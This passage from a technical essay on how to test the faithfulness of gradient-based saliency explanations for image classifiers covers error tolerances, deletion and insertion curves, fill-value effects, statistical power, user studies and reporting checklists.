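$$2\tanh(p/2)+\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{3072}\pm z_i^2$$

The first term follows the prediction when p is small and levels off at 2. The second is the effect of curvature, where zᵢ is the distance moved in direction i. Half of the directions curve upwards and half downwards. The gradient has length 1, and the absolute values of its entries add up to 44. We assume that the curvature term cancels out for the targeted changes. The table gives the expected results and includes only the upward targeted change.

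| Size of change | Correlation, random changes | Relative error, random changes | Predicted rise, targeted | Actual rise, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 4% | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 36% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 97% | 4.4 | 1.95 |

For random changes of size 0.01, the correlation passes but the relative error fails. Correlation alone can be misleading, because predictions that are all ten times too large still correlate perfectly with the true values. Under the rule, the user would either stop using this gradient for random changes larger than 0.001 or test sizes between 0.001 and 0.01. In this example, the relative error reaches 20% at a size of about 0.005.

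The gradient remains accurate for the targeted change at 0.01, so the two kinds of change should be tested separately. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) ran a similar targeted test on a trained network and found excellent agreement with the linear prediction for small changes. The linear prediction also closely predicted the size of change at which the second-highest logit overtook the highest.

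Passing the protocol is evidence only about the kinds of change it tests. Someone who wants to know the effect of covering an object has to cover objects, and results can differ a lot between kinds of change. In *Restricting the Flow* (2020), the Sensitivity-n scores of all methods on ResNet-50 stayed in the lowest tenth of the scale when the test removed scattered single pixels, but rose to 30% of the scale when it removed tiles of 8 by 8 pixels. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) removes whole segments of the image, partly because an image has far fewer segments than pixels, so 100 random subsets represent them better.

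### Sample size and multiple comparisons

With 100 random changes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.90 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.93, and from 0.05 to 0.42 for a correlation of 0.25. So 100 changes are enough to tell a good gradient from a bad one, but not to decide close cases.

These intervals describe one image. Repeating the draws with five random seeds shows whether the result depends on the noise, but it adds no information about other images. A claim about the classifier in general requires a random sample of images, with the sample size counted in images, not noisy copies. If the gradient passes on all 100 images in a sample, it could still fail on up to 3% of other images, at 95% confidence. A claim about a training method also requires testing several networks trained from different seeds.

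The three sizes take 306 runs of the network per image for each seed, so five seeds and 100 images take 153,000 runs. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) reports an average of 0.004 seconds for an explanation that includes a full run of an ImageNet classifier. At that speed, the whole protocol takes about ten minutes on one graphics card.

Researchers often compare many explanation methods, noise levels and baselines at once. If 20 of them are no better than random, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks better at the 5% level is 64%. Holm's correction requires the smallest of the 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. After this correction, *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) found no significant difference between Grad-CAM and a smoothed version of Integrated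 Gradients. No correction helps if a researcher tries many settings and reports only the best. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the settings on one set of images and running the final test on another.

### Whether the model relies on a feature

To show that a model relies on a watermark, an auditor can replace the watermark with whatever would plausibly be behind it and see whether the output changes. The replacement has to look realistic without containing the feature being tested. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. If an image generator fills in the deleted background, it will probably paint more snow, and the output will hardly change even though the classifier relies on snow. To test for that reliance, the auditor has to ask the generator for a background without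 snow, such as grass.

Changing a feature may also have no effect because another feature carries the same information, as "moving" did for "superb". The lack of effect is then only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature, and the auditor has to change both.

Comparing an explanation's ranking with random and simple rankings matters because removing features can have an effect whichever ones are removed. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) took a decision-tree model and removed the input features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest. The fidelity score was about 0.62 whether the test removed 3 features or 82, and almost the same for both methods. Such a score can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. According to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025), researchers commonly test whether an explanation differs significantly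 from random or naive ones. For photographs, an edge filter and the distance from the centre are useful naive rankings, because the main object usually has edges and is often in the middle.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion curves are the most popular way to score pixel rankings. Deletion replaces pixels with a fill value, such as black, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the network's output after each step. Insertion starts with an image of only the fill value and restores the original pixels in the same order. The score is the area under the curve. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly under deletion, giving a small area, and rise quickly under insertion, giving a large one.

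Not everyone follows this convention. Huang and Chan plot how often the predicted class changes, so a larger deletion area is better, and *DEX-AR* (2026) also counts a larger deletion area as better. A deletion score of 0.3 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how the score is defined.

Most of the images along these curves are unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues tested explanations of ResNet-50 with 11 fills and measured how far the network's internal features were from those of familiar images. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from unfamiliar images, while most of the deletion score came from more familiar ones. Insertion may therefore mainly reward a ranking that quickly brings the network's features close to those of familiar images. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests attributions on tasks with known answers, found that both scores agreed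 only to a limited extent with those answers when the network's response to unseen data affected the result.

One remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on images with missing patches and run the test on the fine-tuned version, as *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) does. The fine-tuned classifier has seen missing patches in training, but its result applies to the original only if the two classifiers respond alike.

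A deletion test's score also depends on the value that replaces the deleted input. For the linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (0.6, 0.9), setting x₁ to black (0) lowers the output by 1.8 and setting x₂ to black lowers it by 0.9, so removing x₁ first scores better. With mid-grey (0.5) as the replacement, the drops are 0.3 and 0.4, so removing x₂ first scores better. The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x₁ first and so gives the worse order for the grey test. It still predicts all four changes exactly, so a poor deletion score doesn't show that the gradient is wrong.

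Picard and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are optimal when pixels are filled with black, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when random noise is added. As printed, the second result has the wrong sign, because the noise is always positive, so it raises the output at pixels with positive weights. Even so, changing the fill reordered the deletion ranking when they applied more than 15 methods to ResNet-50. Insertion rankings were more stable, but that stability is hard to interpret because the images are unfamiliar to the network.

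Researchers can also optimise an explanation for the score. Huang and Chan note that if a test measures the change in probability when features are zeroed, a method that measures the same change for each feature should in theory be unbeatable. Møller and colleagues openly optimise for the score with Ra-NEM, a method that trains a second network to rank the pixels so that the classifier gets the best possible insertion and deletion curves. They compared nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, using the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

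| Method | Average score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.004 |
| RISE (masks the image many times) | 0.422 | 12.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 | 0.092 |
| Plain gradient | 0.294 | 0.008 |

Ra-NEM's win is good evidence that its ranking predicts the effect of masking pixels in this way, and Ra-NEM also passed a randomisation check. The win is not independent evidence for anything else, because Ra-NEM was trained to do well on this score. Møller and colleagues say that Ra-NEM's values give only the order of the pixels, not the size of each one's effect. They also found that Ra-NEM, RISE and Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order with three fills (black, blur and noise) on one classifier. But Ra-NEM had trained with those same kinds of fill, so a new one would have been a harder test.

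### Testing the end-task

A faithful explanation can be useless to the person who reads it. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes an experiment in which people edited hotel reviews to lower a language model's confidence without changing what a human reader would conclude. The weights of a simple linear model trained to copy the language model's predictions helped them, but explanations from LIME and Integrated Gradients didn't. Galinkin also cites studies in which people tended to believe an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random, so asking users whether they trust or like an explanation can't replace measuring their performance.

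In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration propose four criteria for judging explanations in medical devices. Consistency, plausibility and fidelity concern the explanation itself, while usefulness is its effect on how well people do the task. The researchers cite an experiment in which readers of medical images performed worse when shown deliberately wrong computer marks. Their case study, on heatmaps for 150 synthetic mammograms, measured the first three criteria but not usefulness.

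For the watermark question, a trial could show people some networks that rely on the watermark and some that don't, and ask them which is which. One group would see only predictions, another would also see saliency maps, and a third would see maps taken from unrelated networks. The third group is needed because seeing any map can change people's answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% correct, the trial needs about 290 independent judgements in each group. It needs more if each person makes several judgements, because those are not fully independent.

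### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions:

- R1 to R3 cover the question: the model and the output being explained, the features and how the map displays them, and the baseline.
- R4 to R7 cover the method: how it removes or alters features, its path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties it satisfies, and its sample size, seeds and approximation error.
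- R8 to R10 cover the evidence: a randomisation check, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known failures that apply.

The checklist would prevent many misunderstandings, since two Integrated Gradients maps with different baselines measure different things. But a study can complete it without giving evidence for its claim. The checklist's example for an image classifier gives an insertion area of 0.74 as evidence of faithfulness, but it omits both the fill and the score of a random ranking, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good.

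Four additions would close this gap: the claim, the range of changes it covers, the error measured over that range, and the results for random and simple rankings. Lago and colleagues propose a scorecard for medical devices that addresses another omission by including the intended users, their task, the cases in which the method fails, and the design of any user studies.

### Gradients as a source of hypotheses

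Many people who use gradients would say they don't need this much evidence, because they only want to know what to test next. In Møller and colleagues' timings, RISE took about 1,600 times as long as the plain gradient. A ranking that is quick to compute but often wrong can still save most of the work if experiments then check the candidates it ranks highest. Researchers who use attribution patching on language models already work this way.

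Suppose an image collection has 1,000 candidate patches, 20 of which matter, and the 100 patches the gradient ranks highest include 16 of those 20. Testing only those 100 finds 80% of the important patches with a tenth of the work of testing all 1,000. The 84 false alarms require only a few extra runs, so the gradient can be useful for choosing which patches to test even when its relative error is too large for it to serve as a prediction.

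Missed patches are the larger problem. Four important patches remain among the 900 that nobody tested. If the researcher checks 60 of the 900 at random, there is a 76% chance of finding none of the four. Even then, the researcher could say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 43 of the 900 are important. A researcher can therefore report what the experiments confirmed, but a low gradient doesn't show that a feature is unimportant.

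This use also requires someone to run the experiments on images other than the ones that suggested the hypothesis, and to report how many hypotheses failed. Galinkin concludes that relying on current explanation methods may be worse than not using them. That worry is reasonable for maps shown to doctors or loan applicants, who can't run the follow-up experiments. It applies much less to a developer who uses the map to decide what to test.
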